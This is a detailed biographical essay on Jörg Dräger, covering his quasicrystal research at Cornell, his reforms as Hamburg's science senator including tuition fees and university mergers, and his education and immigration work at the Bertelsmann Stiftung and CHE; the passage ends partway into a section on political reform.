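# Jörg Dräger: career from physics and Hamburg politics to the Bertelsmann Stiftung

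## Physics, consulting and a private engineering institute, 1987–2001

Jörg Dräger (born 1968) is a German physicist and manager who served as Hamburg's senator for science from 2001 to 2008 and then sat on the executive board of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German policy foundation, until the end of 2021. Since 2022 he has been executive director of the board of trustees of the Kühne Foundation in Switzerland. His career is of interest mainly because he pressed for changes in German higher education, first from a ministry and then from a foundation, and later wrote about how societies should govern algorithms.

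Germany's 16 federal states pass the laws that govern their universities and pay most of the universities' running costs, while the federal government has a supporting role. Hamburg is both a city and one of these states. Its government is called the Senate and its ministers are called senators, so Hamburg's senator for science is the state minister in charge of the city's universities. Dräger translates the title as "Minister" in *About Me*, the short CV on his website.

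### Hamburg and Cornell

Dräger finished school in Hamburg in 1987, did civilian service in place of military service, and studied physics with a minor in business at the University of Hamburg. After the *Vordiplom*, the intermediate examination in the old German diploma course, he moved to Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. Cornell awarded him a master's degree in theoretical physics in 1993 and a doctorate in 1996. He also worked there as a research assistant from 1991 to 1996, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's official CV (*Kurzvita*) from 2008.

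Dräger's field was mathematical crystallography, the study of the symmetries a crystal can have. At Cornell, the theorist N. David Mermin was reworking the subject with a small group of collaborators. In the lecture notes *Introduction to Fourier-Space Crystallography*, Lifshitz (1995) traces their approach to a 1962 proposal by Arthur Bienenstock and Paul Ewald. Daniel Rokhsar, David Wright and Mermin turned it into a practical scheme for both repeating and non-repeating crystals. Lifshitz names Dräger among the later contributors and lists a conference paper on "tetrahedral quasicrystals" that Dräger wrote with Lifshitz and Mermin.

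A discovery in the early 1980s prompted the rebuilding. Crystallographers had thought of a crystal as a pattern of atoms that repeats at regular intervals. When X-rays pass through one, the waves scattered by the atoms reinforce each other in certain exact directions and cancel almost everywhere else, producing sharp spots on the detector called Bragg peaks. For some seventy years, crystallographers treated order and repetition as the same thing. A repeating pattern cannot have certain symmetries, such as fivefold rotation, but Dan Shechtman found a solid that had a forbidden symmetry and still gave sharp peaks. *Symmetry Breaking and Order in the Age of Quasicrystals* (Lifshitz, 2011) recounts how early scepticism gave way to full recognition, and Shechtman received the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In the meantime, the International Union of Crystallography had dropped repetition from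 its definition of a crystal, which became "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram".

Quasicrystals, ordered solids that never repeat, still had to be classified. Crystallographers sort repeating crystals into 230 "space groups" according to the shifts, rotations and reflections that carry a crystal exactly onto itself. A quasicrystal has no such shifts and in general no such rotations, so this method cannot be applied to it.

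### Two ways to handle a pattern that never repeats

The difficulty already appears in one dimension, in the sum cos(x) + cos(√2·x). At x = 0 both waves are at their crests and the sum is 2, its maximum. For the sum to reach 2 again, x and √2·x would both have to be whole multiples of 2π, which is impossible because √2 is not a ratio of two whole numbers. The sum therefore never repeats, although it consists of just two pure waves and its diffraction pattern would be perfectly sharp.

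One school, which Ted Janssen of the University of Nijmegen helped to found in the 1970s, deals with this by adding dimensions. In *Embedding in superspace*, Janssen (2006) obtains a non-repeating function of one variable from a function of several variables that repeats in each of them. Here the repeating function is cos(x) + cos(y), which looks like an endless egg box over a flat plane, with a summit every 2π in both directions. Its height along the straight line y = √2·x is the original sum. The line passes over only one summit, at the origin. Crystallographers call the larger space "superspace". Once they have a repeating pattern there, they can apply the traditional methods to it, though the number of dimensions grows quickly. A quasicrystal with icosahedral symmetry needs six.

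Mermin wanted to stay in three dimensions. He starts with a list of wave vectors, one for each Bragg peak, each giving the direction and spacing of one wave in the material's density. He then relaxes what it means for two densities to be "the same". Two densities are *indistinguishable* if all their statistical correlations agree. This means that the product of the densities at any number of points at fixed distances from each other, averaged over the whole material, is the same for both.

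Shifting the phases of the two waves in the example by a and b gives cos(x + a) + cos(√2·x + b). The average product of the values at two points a distance s apart is ½cos(s) + ½cos(√2·s), which doesn't depend on a or b. The same is true for any larger number of points. Only combinations of waves whose wave numbers add up to zero contribute to the average, and because √2 is irrational, each wave in such a combination must be paired with one of the opposite wave number, which cancels the phase shifts. Every choice of a and b is therefore indistinguishable from the original.

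Most of these choices do not give a shifted copy of the original. With a = 0 and b = π, the sum becomes cos(x) − cos(√2·x), which gets arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it. The original reaches 2 once, so no shift turns one exactly into the other. A shift of 12π comes close, leaving the second wave only about five degrees out of step, and longer shifts can come closer. Any finite stretch of one function therefore appears in the other to any desired accuracy. Mermin concludes in *Crystallography Without Periodicity* that nobody could tell from a finite specimen which of the two densities it came from.

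If one wave vector in a real crystal is the sum of two others, its phase shift must be the sum of theirs, up to whole turns. In a repeating crystal, this rule allows only ordinary translations, so the new definition is equivalent to the old one. The rule allows other shifts too in a quasicrystal, which lets symmetry make sense again. A rotation counts as a symmetry if it turns the density into an indistinguishable one, even though the rotated and unrotated materials never match everywhere at once.

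Each such rotation has its own set of phase shifts, and crystals are classified by classifying those sets. This also yields predictions that experiments can check. If a rotation leaves a wave vector unchanged but requires a phase shift of, say, half a turn for that wave, the wave's amplitude must equal minus itself. The amplitude is therefore zero, and the corresponding spot will be missing from the diffraction pattern however sensitive the detector is.

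### The Dräger–Mermin paper and its reception

By the mid-1990s there were two descriptions of the same materials. Mermin had already remarked that his definition of rotational symmetry was mathematically equivalent to the superspace one. In 1996 Dräger and Mermin explained how the two descriptions fit together in "Superspace Groups without the Embedding", a four-page article in *Physical Review Letters* (volume 76, page 1489). Fisher and Rabson's *Applications of Group Cohomology to the Classification of Fourier-Space Quasicrystals* (2003) uses most of the article's definitions and is the easiest account of the construction to follow.

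In the two-wave example, each possible change of phase is a pair of numbers (a, b), and these pairs fill a plane. Pairs of whole multiples of 2π change nothing and form a regular grid on the plane. The plane with this grid is the other school's superspace. Shifting the phases means sliding the line sideways across the egg box.

Dräger and Mermin's general version works the same way. They start from the material's wave vectors and consider every rule that assigns a number to each vector and preserves addition. The rules that assign only whole numbers form the grid, the rules that assign any real numbers form the space around it, and the rotations with their phase shifts supply the rest of the superspace group. The number of dimensions equals the smallest number of wave vectors that can produce all the others by addition and subtraction. This is two in the example, three for an ordinary crystal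 and six for an icosahedral quasicrystal. The extra dimensions come from the freedom to shift phases, so the material does not have to be placed in a higher-dimensional space beforehand.

Later specialists have used the paper mostly as a reference for definitions. Rabson and Fisher, in *Fourier-Space Crystallography as Group Cohomology*, briefly review the method and refer readers to Dräger and Mermin for a fuller explanation. Lifshitz, in *Symmetry of Magnetically Ordered Quasicrystals*, cites Dräger and Mermin for details on sorting lattices of wave vectors into classes.

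Fisher and Rabson, who read the work most closely, also corrected it. Treating a superspace group as a set of rigid motions requires defining lengths and angles in the extra dimensions, which Dräger and Mermin had neglected to do. The gap is small because a suitable definition always exists, though it is not unique. Fisher and Rabson also loosened the conditions under which two quasicrystals belong to the same class, and observed that one of Dräger and Mermin's own notes partly contradicts the stricter version.

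The paper drew less attention outside Mermin's circle. Steurer and Haibach (2006) explain one family of non-repeating crystals in terms of superspace in *Diffraction symmetry*, part of the *International Tables for Crystallography*, the field's standard reference work. They mention Dräger and Mermin in one closing sentence, as "a different approach".

That fits the fate of the Cornell programme as a whole. Mermin complained in the early 1990s that hardly anyone except a few solid-state physicists was paying attention. He returned to the subject in a magazine column in 2000. Janssen (2001) replied in *Elegance in Crystal Symmetry* that the approach was elegant but less new than Mermin claimed, since earlier work on modulated crystals had used the same phase factors. He also objected on practical grounds that anyone who wants to know where the atoms sit, or to study a tiling, must first convert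 the pattern into waves, which he called "an unnecessary detour". Mermin had used the same word for superspace. In a short reply, Mermin (2001) returned the compliment about elegance and maintained that the precise connection between his phases and those of the older theory had only recently become clear.

The 1996 paper concerns the equivalence of the two descriptions, which neither man disputed. It did not settle which one to use. Janssen's objection seems right for locating atoms, and superspace has remained the standard for that purpose. The Cornell method has an advantage in working out which symmetries are possible, because it allows one to reason in ordinary three-dimensional geometry.

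Dräger's other publication from these years was *Simulations for Solid State Physics*, a textbook with software for students and teachers that he produced with the Cornell physicist Robert Silsbee. Cambridge University Press published it in 1997, after Dräger had left research.

### Roland Berger and the Northern Institute of Technology

In 1996 Dräger returned to Germany and worked for two years at the management consultancy Roland Berger in Frankfurt. He then went back to Hamburg to run the Northern Institute of Technology (NIT), a new private institution in the southern district of Harburg.

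The idea for the NIT came from the Technical University of Hamburg-Harburg, the public university next door. Industrial companies increasingly wanted engineers they could send anywhere in the world and who understood management as well as technology. The university planned to work with well-known companies to create an exclusive course for highly talented students from abroad, according to its magazine (TUHH, 2004). The institute was privately funded and took the legal form of a public-private partnership with the university. Such partnerships were then still rare in German higher education.

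Students came from many countries and had to pass a strict selection process. They took a master's course labelled "Global Engineer" that added marketing and management to a technical education. Gottfried von Bismarck, a manager at the Hamburg engineering group Körber, helped develop the institute from the beginning. The university later made him an honorary senator for this work, at a ceremony that Dräger attended as Hamburg's science senator.

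Accounts differ on when Dräger became chief executive of the NIT. He gives 1998, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung says he moved there straight after leaving Roland Berger, which he did in 1998. Other sources give 1999. The university looked back on five years of the NIT in September 2004, which puts the start of its operations in 1999. Dräger most likely took the post in 1998 and spent the first months preparing the opening.

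As chief executive, Dräger ran a small institution that had to compete for students and funders. When the Norwegian economist Odd Gisholt became managing director in 2004, his first priorities were marketing and fundraising, which gives some idea of what the job involved. By then the NIT had come second among 16 private universities in a comparison by the Stifterverband, an association of German donors to science. The ranking was reported in the magazine of the university that had created the NIT, which was not a neutral source. Dräger's contribution to the result also cannot be separated from that of his successors. He had run the institute for about three years when he became Hamburg's senator for science on 31 October 2001, aged 33.

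## Hamburg's senator for science, 2001–2008

The Social Democrats (SPD) lost power in Hamburg in autumn 2001 after governing for 44 years. Ole von Beust of the conservative Christian Democrats (CDU) formed a majority with the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) and a new right-wing populist party led by Ronald Schill, a former judge. Universität Hamburg, where von Beust studied law, calls this alliance a "coalition with risk" in its profile of him.

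Von Beust's government took office at the end of October with Dräger as science senator. He belonged to no party and came straight from the NIT, a public-private partnership. His background suited the new government's plans, which probably helped him get the post. In their coalition agreement, *Vertrag über eine Koalition für die Legislaturperiode 2001*, the three parties promised to support qualified private education providers, work more with business through public-private partnerships and make university management more professional.

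The agreement already contained much of what he later did. The parties wanted universities to manage their own buildings and staff. The ministry would stop controlling them in detail, agree targets with each one and fund them partly by results. The parties also planned more bachelor's and master's degrees, outside checks on the quality of courses, and an end to the central allocation of study places, so that universities could choose their students. They expressly ruled out general tuition fees, and only students who ran four semesters over the standard length of their course would pay.

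The coalition lasted little more than two years. In August 2003 von Beust dismissed Schill, his deputy and interior senator, saying that Schill had threatened to publicise allegations about von Beust's private life. The coalition soon broke up, and the CDU won an absolute majority at an early election in February 2004. Dräger stayed on and took charge of health as well as science. The most disputed health issue was the sale of the city's hospitals, which von Beust pushed through despite a referendum. Dräger handed health over to Birgit Schnieber-Jastram in March 2006 and kept science. The election mattered for the universities because the CDU no longer needed partners. The two most contested university measures, the merger of a small university into a large one and general tuition fees, both came after it.

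### The Dohnanyi commission and the humanities

In 2002 the Senate and the university presidents agreed on a "pact for the future". The city would provide the money and the laws, and the presidents would carry out reforms based on the advice of outside experts. Dräger appointed the experts that summer. Their chairman, Klaus von Dohnanyi, was a Social Democrat who had been federal education minister in the 1970s and mayor of Hamburg in the 1980s, so opponents could not easily dismiss the plan as a CDU project.

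The Dohnanyi commission (2003) delivered its report in January. It thanked two private foundations, the ZEIT-Stiftung and the Körber-Stiftung, without whose money the work would hardly have been possible. The CHE, a higher education reform institute that Dräger later helped to run, worked on the project with his ministry from September 2002 to February 2003.

The commission found that Hamburg's universities had too many small units, that their committees were poorly equipped to make decisions, and that some of their courses did not meet society's needs. It proposed merging departments into larger, partly self-governing units and changing the mix of subjects by 2012.

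The commission had to work within the stable budget that the ministry had guaranteed the universities, so one subject could grow only if another shrank. According to the CHE's *Strukturreform für Hamburgs Hochschulen*, a short description of the project, the planners started from excellence and the expected demand for graduates in each subject. Excellence meant keeping and expanding the strongest areas of research and teaching. They estimated demand from the number of graduates about to retire, the growing share of jobs that require a degree, and a small increase in overall employment.

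This method works best where a degree leads to a particular occupation. The number of civil engineers who will retire in ten years is a reasonable first guess at how many new ones the city will need. Estimating how many historians or linguists it needs is much harder, because most of them will work as something else. A calculation based on retirements is therefore likely to undervalue the humanities, and it doesn't account for research.

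The Senate adopted its guidelines on 17 June 2003. They set the number of first-year places each subject area should have by 2009 and, based on that, a target number of graduates, which was to determine future funding. Dräger's critics objected most to the cuts in the humanities, but the commission's plan also meant 25 percent fewer graduates in civil engineering.

In a September 2004 newspaper interview, which the TUHH quoted in its magazine, Dräger said that the humanities' approach would also fit into a science or business degree, and regretted that nobody had asked how much of their content other subjects could teach. This is a case for teaching the humanities more widely, but it doesn't address the objection of professors who wanted to keep their own departments, since a philosophy course for physics students doesn't replace a philosophy department.

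In October 2004 the CHE ranked the German states by the performance of their universities, and Hamburg came last. The TUHH pointed out that it would have come sixth on its own. The ranking gives some support to the case for reform, but it is not quite independent, because the CHE had helped to design the reform.

### Funding by results and stronger leadership

A university modernisation act passed in 2003 provided the legal basis for much of the rest. The clearest example of the new autonomy Dräger and the coalition had in mind is a construction project at the TUHH. German states normally put up university buildings through their own construction offices, but the TUHH became one of the first universities in the country to act as its own client. It finished the shell of two six-storey buildings in eleven months. In late 2004, before the buildings were finished, the university estimated that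 it would pay €27 million instead of the planned €30 million.

Autonomy came with a new funding system. The ministry divided each university's budget into three "pillars" and tied funding to agreed targets. The number of graduates became an important measure. This gives universities a reason to help students finish, but it can also encourage them to pass weak students. A department that loses students also risks losing money and then finding it harder to attract new ones. In 2007 the ministry and the universities were still working out what a graduate in each subject should cost and whether the three pillars had the intended effect.

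The third change concerned who made decisions. Each university now had a small supervisory board, called a council, alongside its elected academic senate. In 2004, the TUHH's council chose the engineer Edwin Kreuzer as the new president, and the academic senate confirmed him. The University of Hamburg's many departments merged in 2005 into six faculties led by deans with considerable powers.

Dräger set out his reasons in February 2007, when Monika Auweter-Kurtz became the University of Hamburg's first female president. He said in his *Grußwort des Senators für Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2007) that the university needed lean leadership and committees that decided faster. He also wanted flexible teaching loads and performance-related pay, and he suggested "shaping instead of administering" as a motto for the coming years.

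Many professors saw this as an attack on academic self-government. In July 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court partly agreed. It held that parts of Hamburg's university law endangered the freedom of research and teaching guaranteed by the German constitution, because they gave deans too much power and elected faculty councils too little say. Hamburg had to amend the law. It could keep strong deans as long as academics had enough influence over decisions that affected their work.

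### The end of the HWP

The Hamburg University for Economics and Politics (HWP) was a small institution that taught economics, business, law and sociology together. It had begun after the war as an academy for working people, and up to 40 percent of its students had no *Abitur*, the school-leaving certificate that German universities normally require.

The HWP did not want to merge with the University of Hamburg. In *Das Hochschulduell* (2004), a press release issued nineteen days before the election, it said that its future had never depended so much on a vote and that, according to all the information it had, the result would decide whether it remained independent. It interviewed both candidates for mayor and published their answers.

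After the CDU's victory the merger went ahead, and the HWP became part of the University of Hamburg's new faculty of economics and social sciences in 2005. The case for the merger followed from the commission's general argument that small, separate units wasted resources and were hard to manage. The HWP objected, with some grounds, that a larger partner would swallow it. In a statement distributed by the science news service idw, it complained that it would have only a third of the seats on the new faculty's founding council, and that its students would have a single seat. It had no representatives on the university's academic senate, supervisory council, staff council or student parliament.

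The HWP won some concessions in the negotiations. Its courses continued for the time being, it became a department with its own committees, and the rule on students without *Abitur* remained. That rule was the most important concession, because it had made the HWP different from other universities. The university's socioeconomics degree, which continues the HWP's tradition, still admits a large share of its students without *Abitur*.

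### A new university in the HafenCity

While one university disappeared, Dräger founded a new one for architecture and construction. He wanted it in the HafenCity, a district of former docks beside the city centre that Hamburg was turning into housing, offices and public buildings. The university was to be a "lighthouse", a project that would draw attention far beyond Hamburg.

In its June 2003 guidelines, the Senate proposed combining the architecture courses of the art college and the University of Applied Sciences (HAW) with the HAW's civil engineering and surveying courses. It saw no need to involve the TUHH, whose courses in urban planning and civil engineering were working well. In October 2003, however, the art college and the HAW began talks under a former state secretary, Hans-Peter Strenge, and agreed that the TUHH's courses should be open for discussion. By February 2004 they had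 produced two incompatible models, both of which involved the TUHH.

Ulrich Killat, the TUHH's vice-president, wrote in the university's magazine that the TUHH first heard of these talks through rumours, and that Dräger confirmed the main points only at a meeting on 10 June 2004. In September the ministry published its plan for a new university with departments of architecture, civil engineering and urban planning. The TUHH would lose its urban planners, and the new university, ten kilometres away, would compete with it in civil engineering.

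Killat's main argument against the project rested on Dräger's own reforms. The commission wanted a quarter fewer civil engineering graduates in Hamburg, and the new system paid universities according to how many graduates they produced. Killat predicted that two universities would compete for a shrinking number of students, with neither earning enough to run a good course. In a few years a second commission would recommend merging the courses, and the merged course would surely go to the showpiece in the HafenCity, leaving Hamburg without a complete technical university.

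Friedrich Oeser, chairman of the building industry association, made a different point in a letter to Dräger on 2 December 2004. He wrote that construction firms needed both the practical engineers trained at the HAW and the more theoretical ones from the TUHH. If the HAW's course moved to a new university and became more academic, he argued, the practical kind would disappear and two universities would train the theoretical kind. Oeser saw no demand for this and feared that the two courses would "cannibalise" each other.

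Dräger replied to the TUHH that nobody wanted to damage its civil engineering and that there must be no winners and losers. He rejected its offer to run the new institution as one of its faculties because this would weaken the lighthouse effect. He conceded that Germany as a whole did not need the places for architects and civil engineers that Hamburg provided. Killat, who reported these replies, was hardly neutral, but if he reported them correctly, this concession was damaging, because Dräger had justified cuts elsewhere by the demand for graduates. The lighthouse argument is about the reputation of the city and its architecture, and needs different evidence.

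The HafenCity University opened in 2006. It took over architecture from the two other colleges, civil engineering and surveying from the HAW, and urban planning from the TUHH. The TUHH kept its own civil engineering, which its council had considered indispensable. Both universities still teach the subject, so Killat's forecast has not come true so far, and the duplication that he and Oeser complained about remains.

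### Tuition fees

Within two weeks of taking office, Dräger publicly called for tuition fees and more competition between universities. He argued that the universities needed fees to secure their long-term funding. This went further than the coalition agreement, and he could not act on it for several years.

The first obstacle was the agreement itself, and the second was federal law. In 2002 the federal coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had parliament ban fees for a first degree throughout Germany. The ban still allowed fees for students who took much too long, and Hamburg introduced them. Under the 2003 act students received a credit of fee-free semesters, and from 2004 those who had used it up paid €500 a semester.

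Hamburg and five other states governed by the CDU or its Bavarian sister party challenged the federal ban on tuition fees at the Federal Constitutional Court and won on 26 January 2005. The judges ruled on whether the federal parliament had the power to impose the ban, not on whether fees were a good idea. At the time, parliament could pass laws on such matters only if this was necessary to secure equivalent living conditions or the country's legal or economic unity, and the judges found that it was not. They reasoned that fees of about €500 a semester, the amount then under discussion, were small compared with a student's living costs, and that there was no proof they would drive large numbers of students from one state to another. They added that states which charged fees had to take account of people with little money.

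Hamburg's parliament passed a law on general tuition fees in June 2006. From the summer semester of 2007, students paid €500 a semester, or €3,000 for a three-year bachelor's degree. They could take out a loan and repay it after graduating, and some groups, such as students with young children, were exempt.

Student representatives had opposed fees since Dräger's first weeks in office, mainly arguing that they would keep people from poorer families out of university. The government offered the loans in response. These spared students from having to find the money in advance but left them with debt, which weighs more heavily on those whose parents cannot help to pay it off. The protests were mostly peaceful and often imaginative. In February 2004, however, a masked man attacked Dräger at a discussion organised by the student union, and about 30 people prevented the attacker's arrest. The University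 of Hamburg condemned the attack "in the strongest terms", and the student union immediately distanced itself from it.

Dräger defended the fees as additional money for the universities. In his 2007 speech he said that they had received a constant budget plus compensation for inflation for five years, and that this should continue for at least five more. He said fees and a separate "pact for excellence and growth" would add up to €380 million over the next four years. He did not say how much of this would come from students, and the maximum depended on fees lasting for the whole period.

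The general fees lasted only three semesters in the form Dräger introduced. The CDU lost its majority in February 2008 and formed a coalition with the Greens, who opposed fees. As a compromise, the two parties lowered the fee to €375 a semester from the winter semester of 2008/09 and deferred payment until graduates earned more than €30,000 a year. This answered much of the objection about access, because nobody had to pay while studying or on a low income. The Social Democrats returned to power in 2011 and abolished the fees from the winter semester of 2012/13, five and a half years after they were introduced.

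### Departure

Biographical accounts put Dräger last in the February 2008 ranking of state science ministers by the German Association of University Professors and Lecturers, which is based on ratings by its members. They also put him sixth a year later, which is odd because he had left office in May 2008. The poll measures ministers' popularity among the association's members, so it is weak evidence of whether his policies worked, particularly as several of them were meant to reduce professors' influence.

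On 4 March 2008 Dräger announced that he would not serve another term and would move to the Bertelsmann Stiftung. The left-leaning newspaper *taz* called him a "bulldozer in the three-piece suit". Dohnanyi wrote in the *Hamburger Abendblatt* that the city was losing what was presumably its "most effective science senator since 1945". Dohnanyi knew the subject well, but Dräger had also carried out the plan of Dohnanyi's own commission. Both writers thought Dräger had got a great deal done, but they disagreed about whether this was welcome.

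Auweter-Kurtz expressed regret at his departure on behalf of the University of Hamburg. She said she had always found him highly reliable and their cooperation open and constructive. They had worked together for little more than a year, and as president she held the strong position he had wanted for the office. She stepped down in July 2009, after many of the university's professors turned against her style of leadership.

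## Education reform at the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the CHE, from 2008

Reinhard Mohn, who built up the media company Bertelsmann, set up the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 1977 as a charity that designs and runs its own projects instead of mainly giving grants. Its staff commission studies, publish the results and take their proposals to governments. They also develop tools such as the SEIS questionnaire, which many German schools were using to evaluate themselves by 2008. The foundation was then also the majority shareholder of Bertelsmann AG.

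Dräger joined the Bertelsmann Stiftung's executive board on 1 July 2008 and took charge of education. He later also took responsibility for integration and, for a time, democracy. He was deputy chair of the trustees of the Expert Council of German Foundations on Integration and Migration. By 2017 he was also teaching public management at the Hertie School, a private university for public policy in Berlin.

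*Wochendienst Nr. 10* (2008), from the Hamburg government's press office (Pressestelle des Senats), gives Dräger's reasons for leaving politics. He said the decision had been very hard, but that at about 40 he wanted a new challenge and the chance to work on education with plenty of room to think and a long time horizon. He announced his departure nine days after the CDU lost its majority, but the election result was probably not the cause, since von Beust said Dräger had told him "some time ago".

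### The CHE and its ranking

Dräger's second post was at the CHE, which he ran with Frank Ziegele, a specialist in university funding who had worked there since 1996. The foundation and the German Rectors' Conference, the association of German universities, had set up the institute in 1994. It had advised Dräger when he was a senator.

In an April 2008 interview, Dräger called for more rankings and more autonomy for universities. The two demands fit together, because a ministry that stops controlling universities closely needs another way to monitor their performance. His best evidence for autonomy came from Hamburg, which, according to the Senate's press office, had over 25 percent more graduates than in 2000/01 and 10 percent more students. But the science budget had also grown by 22.8 percent between 2000 and 2007, and the new funding system rewarded universities for each graduate, so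 these figures cannot show how much autonomy contributed.

The CHE has published its university ranking every year since 1998, and the weekly *Die Zeit* has carried it since 2005. The ranking compares departments within one subject. In sociology it used about 18 indicators, including the number of doctorates and the outside research money raised per academic. Professors name up to five universities they consider leading in research, and a department counts as highly reputed if at least a quarter of them name it. Students rate the conditions on their course, with up to 500 invited from each department.

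The CHE sorts departments into a top, middle and bottom group for each indicator separately, rather than combining the indicators into a single ranking. For the student ratings, it calculates the range in which a department's true average probably lies, and places the department in the top group only if the whole range is better than the average for the subject. A narrow lead based on a few answers is therefore not enough. Where the result is too uncertain, the CHE leaves the field blank.

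In 2011 the sociology institute at the University of Jena, which had repeatedly done very well in the ranking, decided to stop taking part. The German Sociological Association (DGS) then examined the method and in April 2012 called on all sociology institutes to withdraw. It gave its reasons in *Wissenschaftliche Evaluation ja* (2012), which reported that only 19.3 percent of sociology students had answered the survey, and that at a third of the universities fewer than 30 had.

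The DGS also objected to the way the CHE measured research. If a department of 20 academics raises €1 million, that is €50,000 each. If the state then pays for five more people to teach a growing number of students, the figure falls to €40,000, although nobody is doing less research. The printed version showed only five or six of the indicators, and for the quality of research and teaching it relied entirely on the two opinion surveys. The association feared that university managers and ministries would cut departments on this basis, so a poor rating could make a department worse.

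The DGS had offered to keep supplying data if the CHE dropped the groups for sociology, but the CHE was not interested, as the sociologist Stephan Lessenich (2012) reports in *Ausstieg aus dem CHE-Ranking?*

In a press statement, the CHE called the criticism untenable. In a longer reply (CHE 2012), it conceded that fewer than 30 students had answered at about two thirds of the sociology departments, which was worse than the DGS had claimed, but maintained that the answers were still representative. Most departments had invited every eligible student, and the CHE found no sign of bias by sex, school grades or length of study. In 62 departments at ten universities, students who answered only after a reminder gave much the same ratings as those who answered at once.

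This last test is useful but limited, because students who need a reminder do still reply, and four fifths of the sociologists never did. Inviting everyone doesn't solve that problem either.

The CHE had a better answer to the political criticism. It argued that universities had always differed in quality and that departments could use the ranking results against their own managers. In 2010, psychology students in Klagenfurt, Austria, had occupied the rector's office and cited the ranking to support their demand for better conditions.

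Seventy percent of the sociology institutes joined the boycott, according to the DGS's *Verbesserungen am CHE-Ranking nicht überzeugend* (2015). The German Educational Research Association (DGfE) also advised its members not to take part. Sociology returned only in 2024, after Dräger had left the CHE. By then a joint advisory board had thoroughly revised the survey. According to Berghoff, Blasius and colleagues in *Das Fach Soziologie im CHE Ranking 2024/2025*, the revision dealt with the earlier objections. A former critic quoted by Hahmann (2024) for the DGS was satisfied with the changes. The critic recalled that extremely positive ratings had rested on ten or fewer students, very probably student assistants chosen for the purpose. The sociologists seem to have been largely right about the survey.

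### Schools and *Dichter, Denker, Schulversager*

As a senator Dräger had dealt with universities, but at the foundation he turned increasingly to schools. He presented his views in *Dichter, Denker, Schulversager* ("Poets, thinkers, school failures", 2011). The book grew out of discussions with Klaus von Dohnanyi, who contributed a "political user's guide" to getting the proposals adopted.

Dräger starts by saying that one in five young people in Germany could barely read or do arithmetic, and that success at school depended more on the parents than in almost any other developed country. Only one in five socially disadvantaged pupils reached a high standard.

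Dräger blames a long political quarrel in which conservatives and liberals wanted schools that got the most out of strong pupils, Social Democrats wanted equal chances, and both sides treated these aims as opposites. Canada had pursued both aims together and overtaken Germany on each. German states also kept changing the types of school they offered, often after a change of government, and each change frustrated teachers and disrupted pupils' education. Dräger compares this to surgeons operating differently depending on which parties are in power. He thinks several kinds of school system can work and that good teaching matters more than the choice between them.

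In his foreword to the 2013 paperback, Dräger admits that he and the other education ministers had argued mainly about structures, and that he had thought too little about new research, teaching methods and teacher training. His record in Hamburg consisted largely of mergers, new faculties and a new university.

The book also argues on economic grounds that the country was paying to repair damage that better schooling could have prevented, since social spending took up more than half of all federal, state and local budgets and education a much smaller share. The argument has some merit, but the comparison exaggerates the possible savings, because a large part of social spending goes to pensioners, whom school reform would not affect.

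His examples of success need similar care. According to the paperback's cover text, eight teachers in Sweden took over one of the country's weakest classes and made it the best in half a year. One class can show that such progress is possible, but not that a state with tens of thousands of classes could repeat it.

Based on this analysis, Dräger said in 2010 that an immediate programme for schools in deprived districts was overdue. He also supported all-day schools, a considerable change in a country where lessons traditionally ended around midday. More hours at school are one way to make children less dependent on what their parents can offer. The first chapter of his book is called "Learning earlier, more and for longer".

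All-day schools need more staff, however, and by 2017 there were too few teachers, especially in primary schools. In an article for *Die Welt* that year, which he summarises on the *Media* page of his website, Dräger said that money was not the real difficulty. He proposed recruiting people from other careers and refugees who had been teachers, letting teachers qualify in one subject instead of two, and accepting larger classes for a time. He also wanted states to put off lengthening secondary school by a year. He acknowledged that the proposal for larger classes was unpopular, and it is hard to reconcile with the individual attention he wanted for weak pupils.

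He also wanted the states to measure and compare their results. In a 2013 radio interview he said there was no point in having 16 education systems unless they could learn from one another, which required data. The ranking reflects the same thinking, that schools and universities should be free to choose their methods and the public should be able to see how well they work.

### Immigration and the €3,300 figure

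Dräger argued that Germany should make it easier for skilled workers from outside the EU to immigrate. Writing in the magazine *Cicero* in 2017, he put the number of vacancies at 1.1 million. Most qualified immigrants came from other European countries, whose populations were also ageing, so Germany could not rely on them forever. Recent refugees could fill only a few of the jobs, and he thought the country should take them in for humanitarian rather than economic reasons. He called for a modern immigration act to replace a "jungle of regulations".

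In 2012, two thirds of Germans surveyed by the foundation thought that immigration burdened the welfare system. The foundation commissioned the economist Holger Bonin of the Centre for European Economic Research (ZEW) in Mannheim to check whether it did. *Der Beitrag von Ausländern und künftiger Zuwanderung zum deutschen Staatshaushalt* (Bonin 2014) used data from the Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey that questions the same households every year, to compare the taxes and social contributions that foreigners paid with the benefits they received and an estimate of what their education cost.

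In 2012, the 6.6 million residents without a German passport paid €22 billion more in taxes and social contributions than they received in state benefits, or about €3,300 each. The Bertelsmann Stiftung announced this under the title *Welfare state profits from migration*. The figure spread rapidly through the media in late 2014, while the number of asylum seekers was rising and the anti-immigration movement Pegida was marching in Dresden.

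Hans-Werner Sinn, then president of the ifo Institute in Munich, objected that the figure left out the cost of most of what the state does. In *Eine Nachlese zur Migrationsdebatte*, Sinn (2015) pointed out that Bonin himself had calculated a lifetime loss of €79,000 per foreigner when he counted all costs. Sinn himself calculated a loss of €1,800 per head for a single year.

Sinn's and Bonin's estimates differed by €5,100 a year, mainly because they disagreed about how to count general public spending, such as roads, administration and defence. If every resident is assigned an equal share of this spending, most people on low incomes cost the state more than they pay. But defence spending does not rise when one more person moves to Germany, so an equal share overstates the cost of an additional immigrant. In *Ist Migration ein Verlustgeschäft für den Staat?* (2016), the migration economist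 Herbert Brücker accepted part of Sinn's argument but considered his result doubtful.

Bonin's figure of €3,300 was a fair answer to the narrow question of whether foreigners paid in more than they received in benefits. It did not show that immigration relieves the budget as a whole, and Bonin (2016) later said that the public had partly misunderstood it. The foundation had contributed to the misunderstanding by referring to profit in its headline.

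A newer estimate by Martin Werding (2025), who had worked with Sinn on an earlier, unfavourable calculation, comes closer to the policy question. It compares Germany's future public finances with and without an extra 200,000 immigrants a year, and finds that each additional immigrant relieves the budget by €7,100 a year. This supports Dräger's position better than the study his own foundation had published, though the Robert Bosch Stiftung, another foundation with an interest in social policy, paid for Werding's study.

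### A method for political reform

The foundation had often failed to get its proposals adopted, even with good evidence. Dräger and two colleagues, Christina Tillmann and Frank Frick, describe presenting a carefully researched plan to politicians who agreed that something had to change but rejected the plan. The timing would have helped the opposition, the plan was hard to explain to voters, and the party had already asked too much of one group of its supporters. The foundation's staff began studying such failures in 2006.

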